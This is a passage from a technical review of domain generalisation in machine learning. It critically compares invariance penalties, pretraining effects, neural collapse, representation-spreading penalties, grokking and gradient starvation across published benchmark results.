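| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

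No method beat plain training by more than one point under any of the rules. Plain training also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for four of the datasets, reaching 85.7% on PACS against 84.5% for the best earlier method. They suspect that the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and accept that some of the older methods might improve with the same changes. Giving every method 20 trials can also disadvantage methods with more settings, because the trials cover the possible combinations more thinly.

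### How the choice of settings decides the result

On Colored MNIST, the ranking of IRM and plain training depends on the selection rule. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. (These figures average over all three domains as the test domain, so they are not comparable with the 17.1% that plain training reached on the hardest one.)

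When the training domains are the two where colour usually agrees with the label, a network that uses colour scores higher on held-back images from them than one that uses the digit. Choosing settings by accuracy on these images therefore rules out a penalty weight that makes the network ignore colour, even if the search finds one. This selection method works against any method that is meant to give up accuracy on the training domains.

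Leaving out one training domain at a time doesn't solve the problem on Colored MNIST, which has only two training domains. Each trial network trains on a single domain, so the IRM penalty has no second domain to compare it with. Colour also still predicts the label well in the domain left out.

Choosing a network by its accuracy on the test domain finds the right one, but requires labels that would not exist in a real application. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, and they limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain. Even with that limit, the accuracy of plain training on Terra Incognita rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. A paper that tuned its new method on the test domain and its baseline on the training domains could report a gain of five points even if the method were no better.

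IRM's small lead in the last column of the table comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it scored about 1.8 points lower than plain training on average, even with its settings chosen on the test domain. A better selection rule might therefore help IRM on data with a strong, simple shortcut, but there is little sign that it would make IRM better than plain training in general. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every new method specify its own selection rule, because all such rules rely on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains.

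### Natural shifts in WILDS

In WILDS, Koh and colleagues instead chose settings using labelled data from validation domains that differ from both the training and the test domains. For the wildlife photographs, the validation images came from a third set of cameras. This measures transfer to a new domain without using the test domain, but it requires labels from more domains.

CORAL and IRM still did worse than plain training on most of the datasets. The figures below are percentages, except in the wealth row, which gives correlations.

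| Task and test data | Measure | Plain training | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | F1 score | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 |
| Tumour patches, new hospital | Accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Cell images, new experimental batches | Accuracy | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 |
| Molecules, new structural families | Average precision | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | Accuracy | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
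| Land use, later years and worst region | Accuracy | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | Correlation | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Product reviews, new users | 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| Code completion, new repositories | Accuracy | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 |

The tumour result is less certain because accuracy at the new hospital varied widely between runs. On the molecules, the standard deviations were 0.5 points or less, so the harm from both penalties is clear.

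The main exception is toxic comment classification, where CORAL and IRM improved on plain training. The demographic groups in this task all occur in training, and the test measures accuracy on the worst-performing group. Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with larger errors and puts no condition on the representation, did even better, at 70.0%. The gains from CORAL and IRM are therefore weak evidence that this task needs invariant representations.

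### The multimodal benchmark of 2026

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, May 2026) repeats this comparison for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It compares plain training with eight specialised methods on six datasets, using 7,402 trained networks. The tasks were recognising actions, diagnosing faults in motors, and judging sentiment in recorded speech. The shifts included new kitchens, a change from humans to animals or cartoons, new motor speeds, and a new language.

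All methods used the same networks, data splits and optimisers. Dong and colleagues tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose among them using held-back data from the training domains. They then retrained the chosen version with two more random seeds and averaged the results. The table gives results for training on several domains, with video and sound as the inputs for both action tasks.

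| Task | Plain training | Adversarial method (JAT) | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens | 59.78% | 62.98% | 64.87% | 71.05% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons | 68.93% | 69.75% | 70.95% | 92.81% |
| Motor faults at new speeds | 69.90% | 70.88% | 78.23% | 99.87% |
| Sentiment in new datasets | 65.63% | 66.14% | 66.60% | 75.22% |

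Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That seems fair for the second and fourth rows, but less so for motor faults, where the best method gained more than eight points. However, the method that did best in new kitchens did slightly worse than plain training on motor faults, so a user could not have picked the best method for one task from the results on another.

The column of best results also makes the specialised methods look better than they are, because it takes the highest of eight test scores. On the action task with humans, animals and cartoons, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was typically about 1.4 points. If all eight methods were equal to plain training, the best average over three seeds would still tend to be about one point ahead by chance, compared with the observed lead of two points.

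Of the methods here, JAT is the most similar to the penalties described above, because it uses gradient reversal to make domains harder to tell apart. With the standard networks, its average accuracy was 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than plain training's in all ten multi-domain comparisons. This is more encouraging than the DomainBed result for domain-adversarial training, but JAT also acts separately on each type of input, so the gain may not come from matching domains alone. In new kitchens, its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 0.04 when Dong and colleagues replaced the video and sound encoders with transformers.

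Adding training domains improved accuracy more than using a better method. With plain training, accuracy in new kitchens rose 8.5 points, from 51.25% with one training domain to 59.78% with two, and the best specialised method added another 5.1 points. On motor faults, accuracy rose from 42.63% with one training domain to 69.90% with three. The extra domains also added more examples, so these figures don't isolate the effect of variety.

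### Recent methods that report gains

In reported results, some newer methods beat plain training by larger margins on the DomainBed datasets. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, used a contrastive loss, which pulls chosen pairs of representations together and pushes others apart. Some pairs are images of the same class from different domains, which encourages agreement within each class. Others match an image's representation with the one from the original pretrained network. The method also trains a small extra network to reconstruct the pretrained representation.

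| Dataset | Plain training | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Office-Home | 67.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| VLCS | 77.3% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.8% | 52.9% | 53.7% |
| DomainNet | 44.0% | 47.0% | 47.5% |

The new method beats plain training by 2.7 to 5.9 points, but it beats the best earlier method by only 0.4 to 1.1. The size of the gain over plain training also depends on the baseline, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 85.7% on PACS with plain training. The gains were much larger when only 5% of the Office-Home training images had labels. The new method then reached 57.5%, compared with 53.2% for the best earlier method and 41.2% for plain training.

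Wei and colleagues also tested their method on Office-Home with parts removed. With none of the new parts, accuracy was 70.6%, the same as SWAD, a method that averages the network's weights over the course of training. About half of the 5.9-point gain over plain training was therefore present before the contrastive loss was added. Adding the two parts that tie the network to its pretrained representations raised accuracy to 73.1%. Adding cross-domain pairs as well gave 73.0%, or 73.5% with stronger augmentation. Pulling domains together thus seems to add little or nothing once the network stays close to its pretrained representations.

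Better tuning of plain training can also close such gaps. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites ERM++, a 2025 version of plain training with more thorough tuning, which outperformed all the recent specialised methods it was compared with on DomainBed.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts

One objection to these results is that invariance cannot improve scores on these benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) start from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

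A harmful shortcut should break the positive correlation between accuracy in the training domains and accuracy in the test domain. On Colored MNIST, for example, relying more on colour raises a network's accuracy in the training domains but lowers it in the test domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on shortcuts, and show that a strong positive correlation should not appear when those conditions hold. They audited leading datasets and found that most still show a strong positive correlation.

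Zhu and colleagues reach a related conclusion from theory. On the usual image benchmarks, a single classifier works well in every domain, so plain training on the pooled data already optimises for the right classifier. Information about the domain helps when the best label for the same input differs between domains. Suppose 90% of one group of readers find a comment offensive, but only 30% of another group of the same size do. The pooled rate is 60%, so the best single answer is "offensive", which is wrong 40% of the time. A classifier that knows the group is wrong only 20% of the time. An invariance penalty would remove the domain information that the classifier needs in this case.

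Averages may also hide harmful shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which higher in-distribution accuracy predicts lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. In one case, according to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions. A search for such groups can turn up some by chance, but their size and their members' shared, recognisable features make chance a less likely explanation.

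These findings explain why a useful penalty might show no gain, but they don't show that the existing penalties are useful. Results on data with known shortcuts are mixed. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a version of Colored MNIST in which IRM reached 72.0% with 500 training examples, against 69.0% for plain training and 82.0% for a network trained on grey images. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 91.0%, 90.0% and 93.0%. IRM closed only about a quarter of the gap between plain training and the grey-image network with 500 examples, and a third with 2,000.

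Distribution matching can do worse than plain training. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested several methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, with very few unlabelled images from the test domain. Most existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than plain training. According to the paper, methods such as domain-adversarial training can align the background or colour instead of the features that determine the label. The paper's own method, which trains against a range of plausible test distributions without matching domains, beat plain training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 6.6 on Colored MNIST.

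### How much of the score comes from pretraining

Another reply is that most DomainBed experiments fine-tune a network pretrained on a large image collection, which may include pictures much like those in the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task requires the test domain to be unseen but doesn't address pretrained weights.

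In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with a version of CLIP, a network trained on about 400 million captioned images. CLIP represents images and text in the same space. Before any fine-tuning, they computed the cosine between the representations of each test image and its label in five DomainBed datasets. They removed images with very low cosines, which were often mislabelled, and images with very high cosines, which often contained the label as text. They then split the remaining images at a cosine of 0.21.

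| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Plain training | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL was again slightly worse than plain training, and both did worse on average than the pretrained network without fine-tuning. CLIPood, which keeps the fine-tuned network close to the original, did much better than either. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what the network learned in pretraining. The alignment score was a much better predictor of accuracy than the similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data, so pretraining on similar images is not enough by itself to make the network accurate.

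The table doesn't support the strongest version of that conclusion. CLIPood's lead over plain training was 13.6 points on well-aligned images and still 10.1 on poorly aligned ones. Some of the drop in scores between the two groups occurred because the poorly aligned images were harder. Even a network trained on the test domain dropped by 15.2 points. Teterwak and colleagues also used each method's recommended settings instead of tuning every method equally, so their comparison is less controlled than the original DomainBed study.

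The benefit of pretraining depends heavily on the task. Dong and colleagues tested a larger CLIP model without training it on the source domains. It scored 91.08% on actions by humans, animals and cartoons, about 20 points more than the best specialised method. In new kitchens, it scored only 32.95%, compared with 59.78% for plain training on kitchen videos. Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 vision-language model, scored at most 39.71% in the new kitchens. Neither model could take vibration signals from a motor as input.

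Models still relied on shortcuts in mid-2025 despite large-scale pretraining. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models on a benchmark of errors caused by spurious correlations, and the best model scored 37.9%.

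## How much a representation should compress its inputs

The penalties covered so far compare domains, so they need a domain label for each example. Other methods don't need these labels because they adjust how widely the representations of a single dataset spread. Some spread the representations over more directions so that the encoder keeps features a later task might need, while others compress them into fewer directions to remove detail. The evidence for spreading comes mostly from tests on new classes, while the evidence for compression comes from tests where the task stays the same.

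### Neural collapse

Ordinary classification training can cause neural collapse without any added penalty, usually once the network already labels nearly every training image correctly. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, describe it by four properties:

1. All images of one class have nearly the same representation.
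2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible.
3. The head's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The head gives each image the label of the nearest class mean.

The arrangement in the second property is a simplex equiangular tight frame. With K classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/(K − 1), so the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle with cosines of −0.5, and those of 100 classes have cosines of about −0.01. No arrangement can make the angle between every pair larger. If K vectors of length 1 have a cosine of c between every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c can't be less than −1/(K − 1).

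Training with the usual cross-entropy loss encourages this compression. Suppose the head scores the correct label 1 point above the alternative for one cat and 3 points above it for another. Their average loss is 0.181. Moving both representations to their midpoint would make the difference 2 points for each cat and lower the average loss to 0.127. Moving every image's representation to its class mean never raises the average loss, because the loss for a fixed linear head is a convex function of the representation. Moving the means apart lowers the loss further, so training keeps encouraging both changes even when accuracy can't improve.

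A common measure of the first property is

NC1 = (1/K) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Σ_W is the covariance of the images around their own class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it isn't zero. A lower value means stronger collapse, and 0 means every class has shrunk to a point.

Collapse may discard features needed to tell new classes apart. For example, fur colour varies among cats but does little to distinguish cats from dogs. If every cat has the same representation, no probe can separate tabby cats from black ones. The means of ten classes also differ along at most nine directions, however many dimensions the representation has.

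This information isn't necessarily lost for classes outside the training set, because the training objective doesn't require the encoder to map every example of an unseen class, such as lorries, to a single point. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Galanti, György and Hutter in which collapse extended to new classes after training on many classes with many examples each. New classes that form tight, separate clusters are easy for a probe to learn.

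In a related pattern, the tunnel effect, a network's early layers build features that a linear classifier can use, and its later layers, the tunnel, compress them with little further benefit on the training classes. Probe accuracy on new classes falls through the tunnel. *The Tunnel Effect* linked this to a fall in numerical rank, the number of directions whose variance exceeds a small fraction of the largest variance. This would explain why the networks in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* had lost useful information by the last layer before the output.

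### An encoder that stays spread out

The one clear use of collapse is that tight clusters leave empty space between them, which makes it easier to notice an image that belongs to none of the training classes. Harun and colleagues therefore tried to prevent collapse in the encoder but restore it just before the output. They placed a small network, called a projector, between the encoder and the head, and made three changes to ordinary training.

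The first change adds an entropy loss to the encoder. After scaling each representation in a batch of N images to length 1, they compute

entropy loss = −(1/N) · Σ log(distance from each point to its nearest neighbour)

Entropy here measures how spread out a distribution is, and it can be estimated from nearest-neighbour distances. The loss grows without limit as these distances approach zero, which prevents complete collapse. Halving every distance adds 0.69 to this loss, or 0.035 to the total loss at the paper's weight of 0.05. A batch of 512 images from 100 classes contains about five per class, so the nearest neighbour in a collapsed representation would normally be an image of the same class. However, the loss doesn't depend on what keeps the points apart, so random noise could lower it as effectively as differences in fur colour.

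Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation in the encoder with group normalisation and weight standardisation. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages over many training images, and those averages may not suit new data. Group normalisation rescales each image's activations using only that image, and weight standardisation rescales the weights of each layer.

The projector's two layers expand 512 numbers to 2,048 and then reduce them to 512. Harun and colleagues set its weights to the simplex arrangement and froze them, so training changed only the encoder and the head. The whole network classifies images and flags unfamiliar ones. For transfer to new classes, they discarded the projector and head and trained a probe on the encoder.

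They trained the networks on ImageNet-100, a set of 126,689 photographs in 100 classes, and averaged the results over eight other datasets, including ones of flowers, birds, pets, aircraft and artistic renditions of objects. This mainly tests transfer to new classes, although ImageNet-100 and the pet dataset both include boxers and Chihuahuas.

| Network | Transfer error, plain | Transfer error, new method | ImageNet-100 error, plain | ImageNet-100 error, new method |
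|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 49.54% | 41.85% | 12.18% | 12.62% |
| ResNet18 | 49.42% | 47.72% | 15.38% | 16.14% |
| ViT-Tiny | 52.68% | 52.63% | 31.78% | 32.04% |

VGG17, a convolutional network, improved on all eight datasets. Its error fell most on flowers, from 42.75% to 25.10%, and on aircraft, from 84.13% to 67.81%. Much of ResNet18's average gain came from flowers, where its error fell by 10 points. On the other seven datasets, it improved by only about 0.5 points on average, and its error on CIFAR-100 rose by 3.9 points. ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, did slightly worse on three of the eight datasets.

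Detection of unfamiliar images improved more consistently. Harun and colleagues set the threshold so that each network accepted 95% of images from its training classes, then measured how many images from the other datasets it also accepted. The plain networks accepted between 90% and 97% of these, close to the 95% expected from guessing. With the new method, VGG17 accepted 65.10%, ResNet18 69.70% and ViT-Tiny 83.16%.

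### How much the entropy loss contributed

Harun and colleagues also trained versions of VGG17 with one part of the method changed.

| Version of VGG17 | NC1 in the encoder | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.18 | 41.85% |
| No entropy loss | 1.31 | 44.56% |
| Batch normalisation restored | 1.40 | 51.96% |
| Trainable projector | 13.95 | 39.38% |
| Head frozen in the simplex arrangement | 3.79 | 57.42% |
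| Squared error in place of cross-entropy | 2.27 | 59.56% |
| Plain network | 0.77 | 49.54% |

Removing the entropy loss, which penalises the representation, lowered performance by 2.7 points, while restoring batch normalisation lowered it by 10.1. The change of normalisation therefore had almost four times as large an effect. The 2.7-point difference is also uncertain because the results do not include the spread over repeated training runs.

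The comparison with the plain network is harder to interpret, because Harun and colleagues don't state which normalisation that network used. If it used batch normalisation, the closest comparison is between the plain network, at 49.54%, and the version with batch normalisation restored, at 51.96%. The entropy loss and the projector together would then have made transfer slightly worse, and the entire gain would come from the new normalisation. If the plain network already used group normalisation, the gain of 7.7 points came from the other parts of the method.

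The result for ViT-Tiny suggests that normalisation was important. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which already works on one image at a time, so they have no batch normalisation to replace. The method still reduced collapse in the transformer's encoder, raising NC1 from 2.47 to 5.77, but transfer error hardly changed.

Across the VGG17 versions, NC1 is also a poor predictor of transfer. The version with a frozen head was less collapsed than the full method, but its transfer error was 15.6 points higher. Within a single VGG17, less collapsed layers tended to transfer better, but the layers also differ in depth, so this doesn't show that collapse caused the difference.

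A separate experiment gives better evidence for the entropy loss. Harun and colleagues trained VGG17 without a projector on only ten ImageNet classes and varied the weight of the loss. Without the loss, transfer error was 77.78% and error on the ten training classes was 9.20%. A weight of 0.1 reduced transfer error to 68.87% and raised training-class error to 9.80%. A weight of 1.0 reduced transfer error further, to 64.96%, but raised training-class error to 12.80%. The benefit was larger than with a hundred classes, which fits the idea that collapse to ten points discards more than collapse to a hundred, although the much smaller training set could also explain the difference.

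Freezing the projector improved detection, reducing the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 74.00% to 65.10%. It also reduced the error on ImageNet-100 from 15.10% to 12.62%. But it made transfer to new classes 2.5 points worse, so a user who cares only about new classes has little reason to freeze the projector.

### Predicting transfer from the training classes

If compression harms transfer, the geometry of the training classes should help predict how well an encoder works on new ones. Chou and colleagues tested this with measures based on how easily a linear boundary separates the classes. They treat each class as a cloud of points and project two clouds onto a random subspace. The critical dimension, N, is the smallest number of dimensions in which the clouds stay separable at least half the time. For P classes,

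N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

D, a version of effective dimension, measures the number of directions in which a class varies, giving more weight to the points that determine where a boundary can go. R is the spread of a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1. It falls when a class shrinks without becoming correspondingly easier to separate, and approaches 0 when the classes collapse to points.

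A lower D makes the training classes easier to separate. With two classes, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 5 reduces N from about 11 to about 6. Training can therefore improve the separation of these classes by lowering D, but still leave the encoder less useful for other classes.

Chou and colleagues trained several kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight penalties and optimisers. They kept networks with at least 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy, then trained probes on CIFAR-100. Across the different kinds of network, those with higher effective dimension, higher utility or a higher within-class participation ratio tended to transfer better. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted transfer weakly and inconsistently. NC1 and numerical rank were less consistent predictors than effective dimension and utility.

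These relationships apply to networks that have learned the training task about equally well. An untrained network has a very high effective dimension and transfers poorly, so a higher dimension is not always better.

The second test used 20 network designs from the PyTorch library, each with an older and a newer set of weights trained on ImageNet. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy. For each design, Chou and colleagues predicted that the set with clearly higher effective dimension and utility would do better on new tasks. They made no prediction if the two measures disagreed or the difference was too small. They then trained probes on nine datasets, including food, cars, textures and skin lesions.

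For RegNet_Y 1.6GF, a convolutional network, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.95% to 80.88% but reduced effective dimension from 11.06 to 8.60. Probe accuracy fell from 53.89% to 40.58% on cars and from 42.75% to 25.86% on aircraft. The rule made a prediction for 14 designs and was right in 92 of 126 cases (73%). Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time across all 20 designs.

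Much of this success comes from a single difference between the older and newer weights. The rule chose the older weights for every design except Wide ResNet, where the geometric measures pointed to the newer weights, which were better on eight of the nine datasets. Always choosing the older weights for all 14 designs would have been right in 85 of the same 126 cases (67%). The 126 predictions are therefore far from independent, and may mostly reflect how PyTorch's newer training recipes affect transfer.

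The rule also worked much better for convolutional networks, with 80 correct predictions out of 99, than for vision transformers, with 12 out of 27. Simpler measures (NC1, numerical rank, participation ratio and various pairs of measures) did about as well overall, with 62% to 76% of predictions correct. These results support a general link between compression and poor transfer, but give little reason to prefer one measure over the others.

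The advantage also depends on keeping the encoder frozen. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on flowers and cars, the older and newer versions eventually reached similar accuracy, but the older ones sometimes learned faster at the start.

### Shifts that leave the classes unchanged

The link between compression and poor performance did not hold for corrupted images. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on versions of the test images altered with noise, fog, pixelation and other changes. The classes were the same, so each network could use its original head, and one that had discarded details such as fur colour could still recognise a cat. Accuracy on the original test images was the best predictor of performance on the corrupted ones, though not in every case.

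In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) found signs that compression may even help with this kind of shift. For checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training, they built graphs linking each CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbours of the same class. They computed the log-determinant of each graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes the graph's connections. The log-determinant grows with the number of ways to connect all the images without forming a loop, so a lower value means a simpler graph. They also measured curvature, which is higher when linked images have overlapping neighbourhoods.

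Across checkpoints, accuracy on shifted versions of CIFAR-10 had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the log-determinant and +0.68 with curvature, so simpler graphs went with better accuracy. But two simpler measures, the average length of the representation vectors (−0.91) and anisotropy (+0.93), had stronger correlations. Anisotropy is higher when variance is less evenly spread over directions. For new classes, the results of Chou and colleagues suggest the opposite pattern.

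Training time could explain much of this more simply. The most accurate checkpoint was the last one, at epoch 199, so any quantity that changed steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. Selecting by log-determinant gave this checkpoint, but so would always choosing the latest. Selecting by curvature alone gave epoch 60, where accuracy was 71.25%, compared with 89.75% at epoch 199. Hazratian and Zia showed that shuffling the labels or the features before building the graphs destroyed the correlations. The measures therefore depend on real class structure, but this doesn't show that they are more informative than the checkpoint's age.

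### Penalties that spread variance evenly

Other penalties act on the covariance matrix to keep a representation spread out. They come from self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on images without labels. A common approach is to train the encoder to give similar representations to two altered copies of each image, such as crops from different places. As with the CORAL loss, the encoder can satisfy this condition trivially by giving every image the same representation.

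Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2022), in *VICReg*, prevent this with two penalties:

variance penalty = (1/d) · Σ max(0, 1 − standard deviation of coordinate j)

covariance penalty = (1/d) · Σ C_ij², over all pairs with i ≠ j

Here d is the number of coordinates and C is their covariance matrix. The variance penalty keeps each coordinate from becoming constant, but it doesn't prevent two coordinates from always being equal. If both have a variance of 1, the variance penalty is zero, but all the variance lies along one diagonal direction, so the participation ratio is 1. The covariance penalty is then (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and it reaches zero only when the coordinates are uncorrelated.

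VICReg applies these terms to the output of an extra network that users discard after training, much as Harun and colleagues discard their projector for transfer. *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (2023) added the penalties to supervised training. According to Chou and colleagues, the resulting feature diversity improved OOD performance in image and video classification.

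Representations can have uncorrelated dimensions and still be confined to a very restricted shape. For example, points spaced evenly around a circle of radius √2 have a variance of 1 along each axis and no covariance, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are both zero. Yet a single number, the angle, is enough to describe each point.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) instead specifies the whole distribution. Its target is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same variance in every direction and no dependence between coordinates. Training projects each batch onto many random directions and penalises the difference between each projection's distribution and a standard bell curve. If the projections match in every direction, the full distribution must match too. The circle would fail this test because its projections pile up near the two ends.

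Their argument for this target starts from not knowing which task will follow. Suppose a linear probe uses least squares on n examples with label noise of variance σ². The total variance of its weights is about

(σ²/n) · (1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_d)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the representation's covariance. Take two directions with a total variance of 2. The sum in brackets is 2 if they share the variance equally, but 10.5 if they have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. For a fixed total, equal variances always give the smallest sum.

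When new data have the same spectrum as the probe's training data, an uneven spectrum does not increase the prediction error, even though it makes some weights more uncertain. Those weights multiply coordinates that hardly vary, which cancels the effect of their uncertainty, so the extra error is about σ²d/n for any spectrum. An uneven spectrum does cause problems if the new data vary more along the weak direction than the training data did, or if the probe penalises large weights, because using a weak direction requires a large weight. The isotropic target is thus a sensible default when the later task is unknown, but it offers no specific protection against data from a new hospital or a shortcut feature.

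The isotropic Gaussian target is incompatible with neural collapse, because a fully collapsed network maps all its images to K points, one per class, while a Gaussian has no separate clusters. A designer who knows the classes and expects them to stay the same may reasonably prefer a representation closer to collapse.

### Compression and delayed generalisation

The strongest reported benefit of lowering dimension comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, noticed that the participation ratio of hidden representations fell before this happened, and tried to bring the change forward. The penalty for each hidden layer is

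μ_(k+1) + μ_(k+2) + … + μ_d

where the μs are the covariance eigenvalues in descending order and k is the target number of directions. Variance along the k largest directions costs nothing, and variance along the rest raises the loss. This pushes in the opposite direction from the entropy loss and VICReg.

The three small tasks were adding two numbers modulo 97, dividing them modulo 97, and composing two rearrangements of five items. The networks trained on a random 30% of all possible pairs and were tested on the rest. The test pairs were new combinations of familiar inputs, but they came from the same distribution as the training pairs, so the experiments involved no distribution shift. The table gives the average number of training steps before test accuracy rose to match training accuracy.

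| Network and task | Standard training | Best version with penalty | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 52.5 times |
| Multilayer perceptron, division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 39.4 times |
| Multilayer perceptron, rearrangements | 300,200 | 12,800 | 23.5 times |
| Transformer, addition | 66,400 | 33,000 | 2.0 times |
| Transformer, division | 89,400 | 48,700 | 1.8 times |
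| Transformer, rearrangements | 72,600 | 48,900 | 1.5 times |

The largest figures exaggerate the typical benefit. Kazanskii chose the best settings by how soon networks succeeded on the test pairs, with no separate validation set. In broader sweeps on the rearrangement task, perceptrons with the penalty took between 149,000 and 274,000 steps on average, at best about twice as fast as standard training. The standard network for addition also used a weak weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. Making the decay ten times stronger, with no penalty on the representations, reduced the time from 362,100 steps to 27,200. The network with the new penalty was about four times faster than that.

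Kazanskii's results also leave the role of dimension unclear. In perceptrons trained on addition without the penalty, the participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer halved after about 19,000 steps. The runs that eventually generalised took another 264,000 steps, so a lower dimension was not enough by itself. With the penalty, runs with targets of 16 and 64 directions, out of 128, both generalised after about 7,000 steps, although the larger target left the representations with a higher participation ratio. Some of the penalty's effect could also come from scale, because shrinking all the representations by the same factor reduces the penalty without changing the participation ratio.

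For transformers, the benefit depended on the size of the network. With 32 numbers per representation, the penalty roughly halved the time needed to learn addition. With 64, all five standard networks succeeded within 200,000 steps, but only two of the five with the penalty did. With 128, only one network with the penalty succeeded. Kazanskii kept the target at four directions for networks of every size, which may be too few for the larger ones.

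## Shortcut features, and whether the encoder or the head is at fault

A penalty that spreads representations out can help if ordinary training discards useful features. But a network trained on data with a shortcut feature can also fail when its encoder has kept all the features the task requires. In Waterbirds, for example, the encoder may represent both the bird and the background, while the head gives the background too much weight. If no linear head could extract a useful feature from the representation, the feature is missing and the network needs a better encoder. If a linear head could extract it but the trained head relies more on the shortcut, the feature is misweighted, and a new head is enough to fix the problem.

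### Gradient starvation

One explanation for missing features is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Once an easy feature has reduced the training loss, little gradient remains for learning other features.

Suppose a classifier predicts a label y, which is −1 or 1, from two readings of an image. The digit reading always equals y. The colour reading is 3y in 95% of images and −3y in the rest. The classifier's score f is a weighted sum of the two readings, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)). The margin, yf, is positive when the prediction is correct.

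Each image changes the digit's weight in proportion to 1/(1 + e^margin), a factor that is 0.5 for every image when both weights are zero. Colour's contribution to the margin initially grows 8.1 times as fast as the digit's, mainly because the colour readings are larger. By the time the margin on the 95% reaches 3, their factor has fallen to 0.05, so they change the digit's weight about a tenth as fast as at the start. The other 5% still produce large gradients, but there are few of them.

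With an added weight penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights, training ends with colour contributing 1.84 to the usual margin and the digit 0.92. When the colour is reversed, the margin is 0.92 − 1.84 = −0.92, so the classifier gets all of those images wrong even though the digit alone would classify them correctly. If the classifier had been trained without the colour reading, the digit would have contributed 1.63.

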